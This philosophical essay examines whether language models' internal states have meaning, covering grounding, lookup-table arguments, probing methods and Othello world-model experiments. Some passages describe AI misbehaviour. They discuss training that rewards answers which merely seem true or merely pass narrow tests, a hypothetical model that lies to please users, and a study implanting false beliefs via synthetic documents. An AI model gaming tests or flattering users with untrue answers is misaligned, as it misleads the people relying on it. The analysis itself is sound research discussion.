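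*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition. It argues that saying a state represents or misrepresents something doesn't explain anything by itself, so a test for representation needn't include the possibility of error. It also objects that Harding makes her claims less general by tying representation to a particular task. A state that helps to choose between "is" and "are" may also help to choose between "it" and "they", and it would be odd to need a separate verdict for each. This second objection is fair. But the possibility of error is necessary for determining whether a model's states can be true or false, even though it isn't needed just to predict verbs.

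Passing the whole test would show only that a model represents something about words. "The scissors are on the table" has a plural verb even if there is only one pair, and "The furniture is in the van" has a singular verb even if there are six chairs. A state that leads to the right verb in both sentences tracks grammatical number rather than the number of objects.

### Tracking words or tracking things

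In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, not to the things they stand for. Harnad asked how symbols could be about things without someone to interpret them, and called this the *symbol grounding problem*. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about the vectors in a language model.

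Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can solve the *vector grounding problem* if its states carry information about things in the world and have a history of selection that gives them the function of carrying it. A text-only model can meet the first requirement indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote the text. They compare this to our thoughts about enriched uranium, which most of us know about only from other people.

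The right kind of history is harder to establish. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who doubts whether a model's history relates its states to the right things, such as cities rather than the names of cities. If a web page says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, pretraining favours "Sydney". If training kept a state because it helped to predict what people write, its function is to track what people write. The state then performed its function when the model predicted "Sydney", and it didn't misrepresent the page or Australia.

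Coelho Mollo and Millière's main reply is that post-training adds another standard. Suppose raters asking for Australia's capital reward "Canberra" over "Sydney" because it is true. Training then strengthens whatever in the model led to "Canberra", and the reward depends on a fact about Australia, not on which answer resembles existing text. If an internal state persists because it carries information about which city is the capital, it has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents Australia when it leads the model to print "Sydney". The model needn't be very accurate for its states to represent the world. An animal that hides from every rustle may be wrong about predators most of the time, but its alarm state still represents predators because the few correct alarms kept its ancestors alive.

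They argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by working out the situation than by memorising the descriptions. The best case is a model that predicts legal moves in a board game from a list of earlier moves. It does better if it tracks the board, and researchers have found states that seem to do this in a model trained on Othello.

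However, a web page can be mistaken about Australia in a way that a list of legal moves can't be mistaken about the board. A model therefore does best at predicting the page about Sydney if it tracks what the writer believed. This doesn't refute the argument, since a writer's beliefs are still something other than words, but it means that the model's state is about those beliefs when we expected it to be about the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit the argument to certain domains.

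Their account implies that models with identical weights, which no probe could tell apart, can differ in content. They imagine one model that goes through pretraining and post-training, and another that happens to reach the same weights by pretraining alone. The second has only whatever content pretraining can provide. A third model that got those weights by pure chance would have no content at first, like Davidson's Swampman, though even brief further training would begin to provide some.

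The account also implies that connecting a model to a camera or a robot doesn't automatically give its states new content. In SayCan, a language model breaks a person's request into steps for a robot, but the model gets no further training on whether the robot succeeds. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, its states therefore gain no new content from the robot. Newer systems learn from images, instructions and movements together, and training keeps the states that help a robot to pick up a cup, for example. Those states plausibly acquire functions that concern cups.

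### Truth and approval

The argument from post-training assumes that training rewards true answers. Often it rewards answers that human raters approve of, so the reward depends on the world through their judgments. That isn't a problem in itself, since our thoughts about uranium depend on physicists in much the same way. But if raters reward answers that only seem true, a state of the model may have the function of tracking what seems true to them.

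The frog example suggests how to decide between these functions. Frogs survived by getting fed, but the activity in a frog's brain represents the fly, because the presence of a fly explains why snapping led to a meal. Similarly, the model may get approval for a good answer, but a state's content depends on what explains the approval. Suppose a chatbot gives the safe dose of a medicine. The facts about the medicine explain the approval if the raters looked up the dose, but not if they went by the answer's confident tone.

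Training records could help to tell these cases apart. Suppose a developer has kept 10,000 rated answers about medicines. Pharmacists check whether each answer is true, and a separate group judges whether it seems true without looking anything up. If the two groups disagree about 1,000 answers, only the original ratings of those answers can show which standard the raters followed. If those ratings match the pharmacists' verdicts on 900 of the 1,000, they mostly rewarded truth, whereas if they match the other group's verdicts on 900, they mostly rewarded seeming true. The instructions given to raters are weaker evidence, because people told to reward accuracy may not be able to recognise it.

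These counts cover the rewards as a whole, but the dispute is about particular states. To investigate those, the developer could repeat post-training from the same starting point, using the pharmacists' verdicts on the 1,000 disputed answers. If a state that leads to confident but wrong doses appears after the original training but not after the new one, it was probably there because of the raters' mistakes.

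The answer may also vary by subject. Raters may know the safe dose of paracetamol but guess at the dose of a rare cancer drug, so a single state could track the truth about common medicines and popular opinion about the others. No ordinary word describes that combination. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may have such "alien" contents because the pressures that shaped them in training differ from those that shaped us.

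Automatic checks remove the need to please a rater. If a model has to write a program that sorts lists, running the program shows whether it works, however persuasive the model's explanation is. But if the developer only tests programs on lists of ten items, training may favour states that track whether a program will pass those tests rather than whether it works.

### Functions that come from use

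On Coelho Mollo and Millière's approach, a model's content depends on training records that outsiders rarely see. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics (2026)* proposes that functions in AI systems come from people's purposes instead. A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and the function of a part of the system is whatever it contributes to that, even if nobody knows what the part does. For example, Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because of mineral structures that the Romans knew nothing about, but on this account the minerals still had the function of forming those structures.

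This would settle the case of the leak detector that a later owner moved to the roof. Its history gives it the function of detecting leaks, but its owner now uses it to detect rain, so on this account a "zorp" caused by dew is false. Likewise, if a hospital uses a chatbot to find safe doses, a state that leads it to recommend a popular but dangerous dose is in error, regardless of what the raters rewarded. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that this fits what interpretability researchers want to know, since they mostly look inside models to explain why they succeed or fail at the tasks people now use them for.

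The drawback is that content changes with the user. If a novelist asks the same chatbot to invent plausible advice for a quack doctor, the state that produced an error in the hospital may be performing its function. Deployment functions also don't solve the vector grounding problem as Coelho Mollo and Millière posed it. They asked whether a model's states could be about the world independently of the meaning people give them, and a theory that relies on users' purposes makes it harder to separate the states' own content from that meaning.

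### Whether the theory presupposes representation

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues more generally that teleosemantics and its main rivals can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything, because each at some point relies on the system already being organised as something that represents. One of Wu's examples is Dretske's later theory, on which a state that merely indicates something becomes a representation during learning. Wu objects that a system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it already has the right causal and functional organisation.

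The example of the 50 printers suggests a reply. Before the engineer tested them, each had a sensor and a wire through which water could cause printing, but none had the function of tracking rain. Her selection relied on that causal connection, which isn't yet a representation. An untrained language model with random weights is in the same position. Its inputs already affect its outputs, but nothing has selected any of its states for doing anything.

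However, Wu has a more demanding kind of representation in mind. The system's later processing must be sensitive to what a state is about, not only to its place in a statistical pattern. A mismatch with the world must also count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. The selected printer doesn't meet this standard, since nothing in it registers that a "zorp" on a dry day was a mistake. In pretraining, a model's weights change in response to its errors, but software separate from the model computes the penalty.

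An agent that runs its own program, sees it crash and withdraws its diagnosis comes closer to tracking the world. Wu could still ask whether the agent is sensitive to the fault in the program or only to statistical patterns in text about faults. To make this testable, Wu would have to say what the agent would do differently in the two cases. For instance, an experimenter could give the agent a program with a kind of fault that its training text never described and see whether it changes the right line.

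## Whether behaviour can tell meaning from mimicry

An agent that repairs a kind of fault its training text never described couldn't have copied the solution from that text. Whether this is evidence of meaning depends on what else could have produced the same behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that could pass any test of conversation without understanding anything.

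### A machine with every reply in store

To build Block's machine, a very large team would list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which all the second person's replies make sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It always has a sensible answer, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any cleverness in its replies, such as a pun, is that of the team member who thought of them.

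Block describes a man who looks like a genius by playing chess against two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves in his game against the other.

Block's conclusion is about intelligence and doesn't directly apply to meaning. Somebody on the team wrote each reply, so the replies can be meaningful English even if the machine means nothing by them. Davidson made the same point about a machine whose programmer knew what its words stood for.

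*Understanding AI* (2024) concludes that behavioural tests can never completely rule out a "semantic zombie", a system that talks as we do but understands nothing. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) gives the example of the false-belief task, in which the subject has to predict that somebody will look for an object where she wrongly thinks it is. A system could pass this test by looking up the right answer in a big enough table.

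### Why no real model is one

A table for an actual language model would be impossibly big. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different texts 100 tokens long is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

Most of these texts are gibberish, but the table would be too large even without them. If only one text in 10³⁰⁰ needed a reply, the table would still need 10¹⁷⁰ entries. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a model with a trillion weights stores only 10¹² numbers.

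Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a memorizing machine could keep up a spoken conversation. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information a word, each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If the machine's storage filled the universe and held one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across), it would run out of replies after 37 seconds. Signals also take time to cross the storage, which reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic storage density would last less than 6 seconds.

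Block expected this objection, and estimated that an hour's conversation would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his target was the claim that intelligence is just the capacity to converse sensibly. That is a good reply to anyone who makes this claim, or a similar one about meaning, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from an actual chatbot's answers, because a physically impossible machine can't have produced them.

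This argument depends on how much the machine can store, which is a fact about its internals. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) includes storage in its measure of intelligence, which divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs by the number of bits the system needs to produce them. A table with 1,024 entries of 100 bits each scores 10/102,400, or about 0.0001, and a bigger table scores lower.

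The count rules out a complete table, but not a mixture of stored replies and tricks. Block suggested combining a smaller store with ELIZA's methods, and thought this might do as well as most people, since they get bored and ramble. *Representation in large language models* considers a "fuzzy" table that groups similar inputs. A translation program that has stored the French for "kitten" could then handle "kitty", because the two words share several pairs of letters. The paper argues that such a program already represents features of its input. That may be right, but in this example the program would represent only how the words are spelled, not anything about cats.

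A system can work out its answers without meaning anything by them. A pocket calculator computes sums rather than looking up the answers, but few people think it means anything by "7".

### Tests of content

Many tests of language models measure skill by counting right answers. Tests of whether a model treats two sentences as meaning the same thing, or one as ruling out the other, are often more useful for finding out about meaning. A model can do well on these tests even if it is wrong about the facts.

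An experimenter could ask whether whales are fish in eight ways, four of them negated, such as "Is it false that whales are fish?" A model that takes whales to be fish should say yes to the four plain questions and no to the four negated ones. If it answered at random, its eight answers would be consistent only about once in 128 attempts. If it agreed with every question, it would contradict itself. A model that consistently counts whales as fish is better evidence of content than one that answers five of the eight questions correctly.

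Models have failed some tests of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a sentence of the form "A is B" can't use it to answer a question about B. They also cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which models about as good as GPT-4o failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle, Cheryl's birthday. Failing when only the details change suggests a model has memorised the familiar version. Both results concern particular tasks and models that are no longer the best.

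Giving a model new definitions keeps it from relying on memorised answers. *Representation in large language models* describes a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 sixty examples of colour names paired with numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue. The examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model had to name colours from another. The right name was among its top three guesses 34 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed all the codes but kept the relations between the colours, so remembered pairings wouldn't help. The model scored 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they paired names and codes at random. The scores are low partly because "wine" counted as wrong if the answer was "dark red", but the model had evidently used the relations between colours to extend an unfamiliar code.

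In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would draw out the consequences of a new fact. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as that a golfer had turned down a move to another tour, and some were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: stating the fact in a prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

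One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Directly edited models did badly on such tasks, much like the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Models given a false fact in a prompt or through the invented documents usually applied it, unless it was absurd.

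The researchers then challenged the models, either by telling them that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, or by having another model argue with them over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it unless it was absurd, and some argued back.

This is good evidence that the model did more than repeat the implanted fact, but there are three reasons for caution. First, the invented documents described some of the false fact's implications, so the model may have read some of the consequences it later gave. The gravity example is harder to explain this way, because the altered law even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Second, another model judged the answers, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones, so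 the results overstate how clear-cut the behaviour was. Third, sticking to a false fact under pressure counts partly against the model, because Davidson's sign of understanding was a willingness to change one's mind for good reasons.

The gravity model also used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An experimenter who had given the model only the physics problems would have concluded that it believed the law.

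### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades, and software called a proof checker confirmed many of the proofs. A proof checker accepts a line only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier lines, so it doesn't fill gaps in an argument as a generous reader of a chatbot's essay might.

When a system proves a statement that nobody had proved before, its training text can't have contained the proof. The text did contain definitions, methods and proofs of related results, but the system still had to find a combination that worked. It couldn't have found one by trying steps at random, since a 200-step proof with 50 options at each step would have about 10³⁴⁰ possible sequences. The proof checker may explain part of the success, because a model can submit many bad attempts and keep the one that passes. But this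 works only if the model's attempts are enormously better than chance.

The proofs are therefore strong evidence of skill at inference. If a word's meaning is its role in inference, they are also some of the best available evidence that a model's "every", "not" and "prime" have their usual meanings.

Checking a system's proofs doesn't show what its words refer to. In plane projective geometry, any two distinct points lie on exactly one line, and any two distinct lines meet at exactly one point. Swapping "point" and "line" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof. A proof checker therefore can't distinguish a system that uses "point" for points from one that uses it for lines.

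This may not matter much in mathematics, because some philosophers think a point is just whatever fits the axioms. It matters more for words like "rain", since speakers of English and English\* would draw the same inferences with the word while talking about different things. To connect the word with the weather, an experimenter needs other kinds of evidence, such as the word's history or a reference game.

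### Believing and merely accepting

The prompted models that gave up their false facts under pressure may never have believed them. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, use a distinction that the philosopher Michael Bratman drew in 1992 between believing something and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may privately doubt that her client was at home on the night of the burglary, but accept it in court and plan her questions accordingly.

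Friedman and Duede argue that a probe can't tell belief from acceptance, because both affect what a system says, have to fit reasonably well with its other states, and can occur across many topics. The difference shows when circumstances change, since beliefs change only in response to evidence, whereas what we accept depends on what is at stake.

Suppose a user tells a model that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, and the model plans delivery routes over it. The user then asks the model to send a 38-tonne lorry across. If the model says it was only going along with the figure, it had accepted the figure without believing it. If it asks to see an inspection report, the result is less clear, since someone who was 95 per cent sure might also check before risking a driver's life. The experimenter should therefore ask the model how likely the figure is to be right, both before and after mentioning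 the lorry. Someone who believes the figure may become more careful once the lorry is mentioned, but their estimate shouldn't change.

Slocum and colleagues provide some support for this argument. Their ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true, both in prompted models and in models trained on the documents. Only the trained models reliably kept those facts under pressure, so the probes had missed an important difference. Stricter probes, trained to distinguish implanted facts from genuine ones, could identify most of the implanted facts. But they point out that a difference in activations doesn't have to mean disbelief.

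Friedman and Duede want researchers to use what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls *severe tests*. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. Asking a model once how hot an oven should be is not a severe test of belief, because a model merely repeating a sentence would pass. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training, standing instructions and available tools, as well as the wording of the prompt and the conversation so far.

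Friedman and Duede cite a 2025 study in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics. The researchers also observed related choices, such as whether a model picked disposable or reusable cutlery. The models' stated views and choices both shifted after they debated the question or read about it. Friedman and Duede value this result because the researchers didn't have to look inside the models to get it. It doesn't yet show whether the models had beliefs, since a believer should also change her mind after reading a good argument. To find out, researchers could compare the effects of good arguments and equally long bad ones.

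Their case shows that internal findings need behavioural tests, but it doesn't show that those tests are enough. Block's machine would pass every test they describe, and we can dismiss it only because we know a real machine couldn't store enough to work that way.

### Stable dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein ask for evidence from both behaviour and interpretability. They argue that a system has a mind, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions, only if it has internal states that represent the world and robust dispositions to act. They conclude that language models meet the first condition and that the evidence on the second is inconclusive.

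Some behaviour looks like action in pursuit of a goal. Coding agents keep trying when a repair fails, and they often write out a plan and then follow it. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a 2024 study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. After playing the responder, one version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers as the proposer, but a version running GPT-4 did not.

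They object that users set an agent's goals, and that an agent typically starts each session with no memory of the last. Its training and instructions may also conflict with one another. They consider instability the most serious problem, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does.

The objection that the agent's goals come from someone else seems the weakest of these. A plumber gets her tasks from her customers, but she still wants the pipe to stop leaking. Lack of memory between sessions is also a poor reason to deny that an agent has goals during a session lasting hours.

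Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two answers to the problem of instability. One, which Chalmers has also considered, is that each conversation has its own subject. The other is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes achieves it by saying what it doesn't believe. This second answer could explain any contradiction as a lie, so it is testable only if it predicts what the model will tell each user. For example, a model whose goal is to please the user should tell someone who hates flying that the train is better, and someone who hates trains that flying is better.

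Finding that a model lacks desires wouldn't show that its sentences are meaningless. Goldstein and Levinstein treat whether the sentences have meaning as a separate question. A model without stable goals might still have internal states with truth conditions, and the first part of their test requires only that.

### What false outputs show

Only something with content can be false. This complicates the common argument that models can't understand what they print because they confidently print falsehoods. If a chatbot invents a court case and we object that no court decided it, we are treating the chatbot's sentence as a claim about courts. A critic who thinks the sentence has no content can say only that readers would *take* it to be false, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye do. The critic then needs to show that a system without content would be more likely to produce such sentences than a system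 with it.

Chalmers's contrast between a stable wrong answer and one that changes with the prompt suggests that the pattern of a model's errors matters more than their number. A stable error is better evidence of content if the model's other answers follow from it, as they did for the model that gave 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes. A few false beliefs then explain many of the model's outputs, and the principle of charity allows for a few false beliefs.

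Invented court cases fall between stable and changing errors. Friedman and Duede cite Sui and colleagues (2024), who found that models' made-up outputs were measurably more like stories than their other outputs. Sui and colleagues compare them to *confabulation*, in which people fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible details to keep a story coherent. An invented case may therefore fit the rest of an answer very well. But if the model denies in a new conversation that the case exists, it probably never had a settled belief that the case was real.

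A false answer can also come from an accurate internal state. *Representation in large language models* describes a driver who has a correct map of Toronto but lines up its compass the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. Another driver's map shows only the highways correctly, but he finds his way as long as he stays on them. If a model's answers consistently put places north of a city to the south of it, we can't tell from those answers whether the model has a reversed map or is reading a correct one in reverse.

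## Whether internal world models show more than correlation

If a model repeatedly places locations south of a city when they are north of it, researchers can search its activations for an internal map that produces these answers. They usually start by training a probe to predict the right answers from the activations, but the probe's accuracy may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned to compute.

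### What the probe adds

Suppose a model's activations recorded only which words it had read. A powerful probe could still learn from them anything that follows from those words, even if the model had never worked it out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their main example is tagging words by part of speech, with 45 tags for categories such as noun and verb. In the matching *control task*, they give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might always be tag 12 and "ran" tag 31. Nothing about English connects these words with these tags, so the probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then compute

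selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the network learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammar. When they shrank the network's hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10, it still got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

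Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task. A probe can therefore succeed at the control by memorising words, while the real task also requires attention to context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that got 74.48 per cent of the random tags right. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random tags. If an activation identifies the word, a probe can easily look up any fixed label for it.

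A good control must rule out the specific shortcut a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when transplanted into another run. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from an activation's position alone. The control probes are therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes score higher than these controls by 0.284 on average for LLaMA 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

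### A board inside a model

The best-known evidence for an internal world model comes from Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so it takes some effort to work out the board position from a list of moves.

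Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which players can place a disc, and it was given neither the board nor the rules. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. On unseen games, the first version's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained model. To check that the model hadn't memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a further version without any games that began with it. In games that did begin with that move, this version's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

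They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. A probe that was a small neural network misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, but about 26 per cent when they trained it on an untrained model's activations.

Van Duijn and colleagues raise the worry that this probe, rather than the model, computed the board. The moves determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from them. The same sort of probe couldn't recover the board from the untrained model, which partly answers the worry. But training might have arranged the information about moves in a form that made the board easier for a probe to compute, even if the model never used a board.

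To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues took an unfinished game, chose a square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. Then they let the model finish its computation. If the altered board allowed, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the model's eight most likely moves and counted each wrong inclusion and each omission as an error. Errors averaged 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the moves for those boards from its training games.

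*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery of a board representation inside an Othello-playing model to a scene in which something outside calls out legal moves while you play Othello. You then find a grid made of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact state of your game. You would conclude that the caller was using the seeds to keep track. When Li and colleagues changed the model's board representation, its predicted moves changed, just as the calls would change if you moved a seed.

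### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the worry about the probe. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent when the labels were colours. The neural-network probe had reached 98.7 per cent.

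Linear probes had trouble with colours because they have to weight the model's numbers in the same way on every turn. Suppose some combination of those numbers is positive when a disc is "mine" and negative when it is "yours". On Black's turns a positive value means the disc is black, and on White's turns it means the disc is white, so a linear probe can't turn this value into a colour.

A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can't replay a game of Othello. Nanda and colleagues also made simpler edits. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a single vector to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc in the same way reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

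The earlier failure of linear probes had suggested that the model didn't encode the board in a simple way, but it did so in a way the researchers weren't looking for. This also means that if one of the model's states is about a disc at all, "this disc belongs to the player to move" describes its content better than "this disc is black".

### Many local rules

A person following the game would keep one board in mind and update it after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that the model can't do this, because it would need a layer for each move and has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. It has to work out the position from the whole list of moves each time.

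OthelloGPT seems to track the board with a large number of local rules. In a 2024 investigation cited in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Jennifer Lin and colleagues found a neuron that updates the model's board after a move that traps discs. If somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 already have discs on them, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, in which case other rules have to correct it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such neurons systematically. According to Cao and colleagues, the neurons that check whether a move would trap discs are mostly in layers 5 and 6.

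The model doesn't always seem to work out the complete board before the legal moves, either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it increasingly often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board. They suggest that it uses simpler methods late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But when they edited the model's internal board in 1,000 late positions, its moves still matched the edited board, with an average of only 0.112 errors.

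A model that uses a patchwork of rules may still represent the board, just as someone who adds up a shop's takings with a different trick for each column can still reach a total that the rest of the accounts depend on. But the patchwork is evidence against the idea that the model has learned the rule of Othello in the compact form a person would state. It is also a reason to expect errors in unusual positions, where the rules' mistakes may not cancel out.

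### Other models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the basic finding beyond one small network. They trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. They also found that the models' board features were highly similar. This similarity is weaker evidence than the edits, because two systems can organise their inputs alike without our knowing what either system's states are about, as Landau and Keren argue about other models.

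In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, a move removes the trapped discs instead of turning them over. Vectors from a probe trained on ordinary Othello could alter the model's representation of the board in this variant nearly as well as those from a probe trained on the variant itself. The model was therefore representing the board in much the same way under both sets of rules.

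Another variant kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the vocabulary, so that the word for one square now named another. The probes' vectors for the two games had a similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to match the other, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors given the same treatment. They then gave the model a game in the ordinary vocabulary and rotated its activations partway through the run. The model predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled vocabulary almost perfectly, unless they rotated the activations at the last layer.

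This shows that the model's board doesn't depend on particular words, but not what the board is about. Swapping the vocabulary doesn't change the pattern of the games, and the model recovers the same pattern both times. For the same reason, a model trained on English\* would end up with the same weights as one trained on English.

### A robot on a grid

Othello transcripts consist of the game's moves. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied texts that leave out more. They used Karel, a simple programming language for steering a robot around an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and markers. Each training text gave five starting grids, the five grids that a program turns them into, and then the program itself. The programs used five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Jin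 and Rinard trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 of these texts, none of which showed where the robot was between the start and the end. When they gave the model 10,000 new sets of grids, it wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of them.

While the model wrote, they probed it after each command for the direction the robot would face, how far it would be from its starting point, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. Averaged over the three questions, a linear probe was right 63.2 per cent of the time, a one-layer neural network 79.1 per cent, and a two-layer network 82.3 per cent. Over the second half of training, these scores rose closely in step with the share of correct programs.

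They also probed for the robot's state after commands that the model hadn't written yet. Two commands ahead, the best probe was right 77.3 per cent of the time. That is only slightly better than the 75.6 per cent that someone would get by knowing the robot's present state and assuming it would stay the same. One command ahead, the probe did worse than this assumption, at 79.2 per cent compared with 83.9 per cent.

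The gap between the linear probe and the others again raises the worry that the activations might have contained only a list of the commands so far, and that the stronger probes learned to run the program. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. For example, "turn right" could now move the robot forward, and "move" could turn it right. If the robot starts facing north on an open grid, the program "turn right, move, move" would then leave it one square to the north, facing south, instead of two squares to the east, facing east.

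Jin and Rinard kept the model and its programs unchanged, relabelled the activations according to new meanings for the commands, and trained new probes. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should have learned the new meanings about as easily as the old ones. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the model had already partly interpreted the commands using their original meanings.

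This is a better control than random labels because the false task has the same structure as the real one. It works only if the new meanings are no harder to compute than the old ones, as when two commands swap meanings. It also shows only where the information was, not whether the model used it to choose its next command. Testing that would require editing the model's internal representation of the robot's position, as Li and colleagues did with the discs on an Othello board.

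Bender and Koller need not object to any of this, because they allowed that unit tests might help a model learn meaning, and the pairs of grids in these training texts serve the same purpose.

### Places, dates and wrong turnings

Nobody wrote down the rules behind ordinary text, so it is harder to say what a world model of it should contain. Places and dates are a good starting point because we know the right answers. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), cited by Chawla and colleagues, found that linear probes could read the coordinates of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models. A probe for latitude computes a score in the same way as the probe for "plural", but the score is a number of degrees instead of a yes or no.

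A probe could predict latitudes fairly well even if the model had no map. If the activation at "Porto" encoded only that the city is in Portugal, the probe could guess the average latitude of Portuguese towns. An experimenter should therefore check whether a probe places Porto about two and a half degrees north of Lisbon even if it hasn't trained on any Portuguese towns. She should also test whether the model uses this information. If she changes the activation so that it encodes a latitude four degrees further south, on the Algarve coast, the model should start to describe the drive from Porto to Lisbon as going north.

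A successful edit doesn't show how much of the world a model has captured. Vafa and colleagues test this by looking for different routes to the same state. Two Othello games can reach the same position, with the same player to move, through different moves. A model that tracks the position should allow the same next moves in both. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that the model trained on championship games fails this test. It predicts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it produces invalid. The model trained on random games didn't have this problem.

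Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys through Manhattan. The models almost always predicted a legal next turn, but the street map implied by their predictions contained streets that don't exist.

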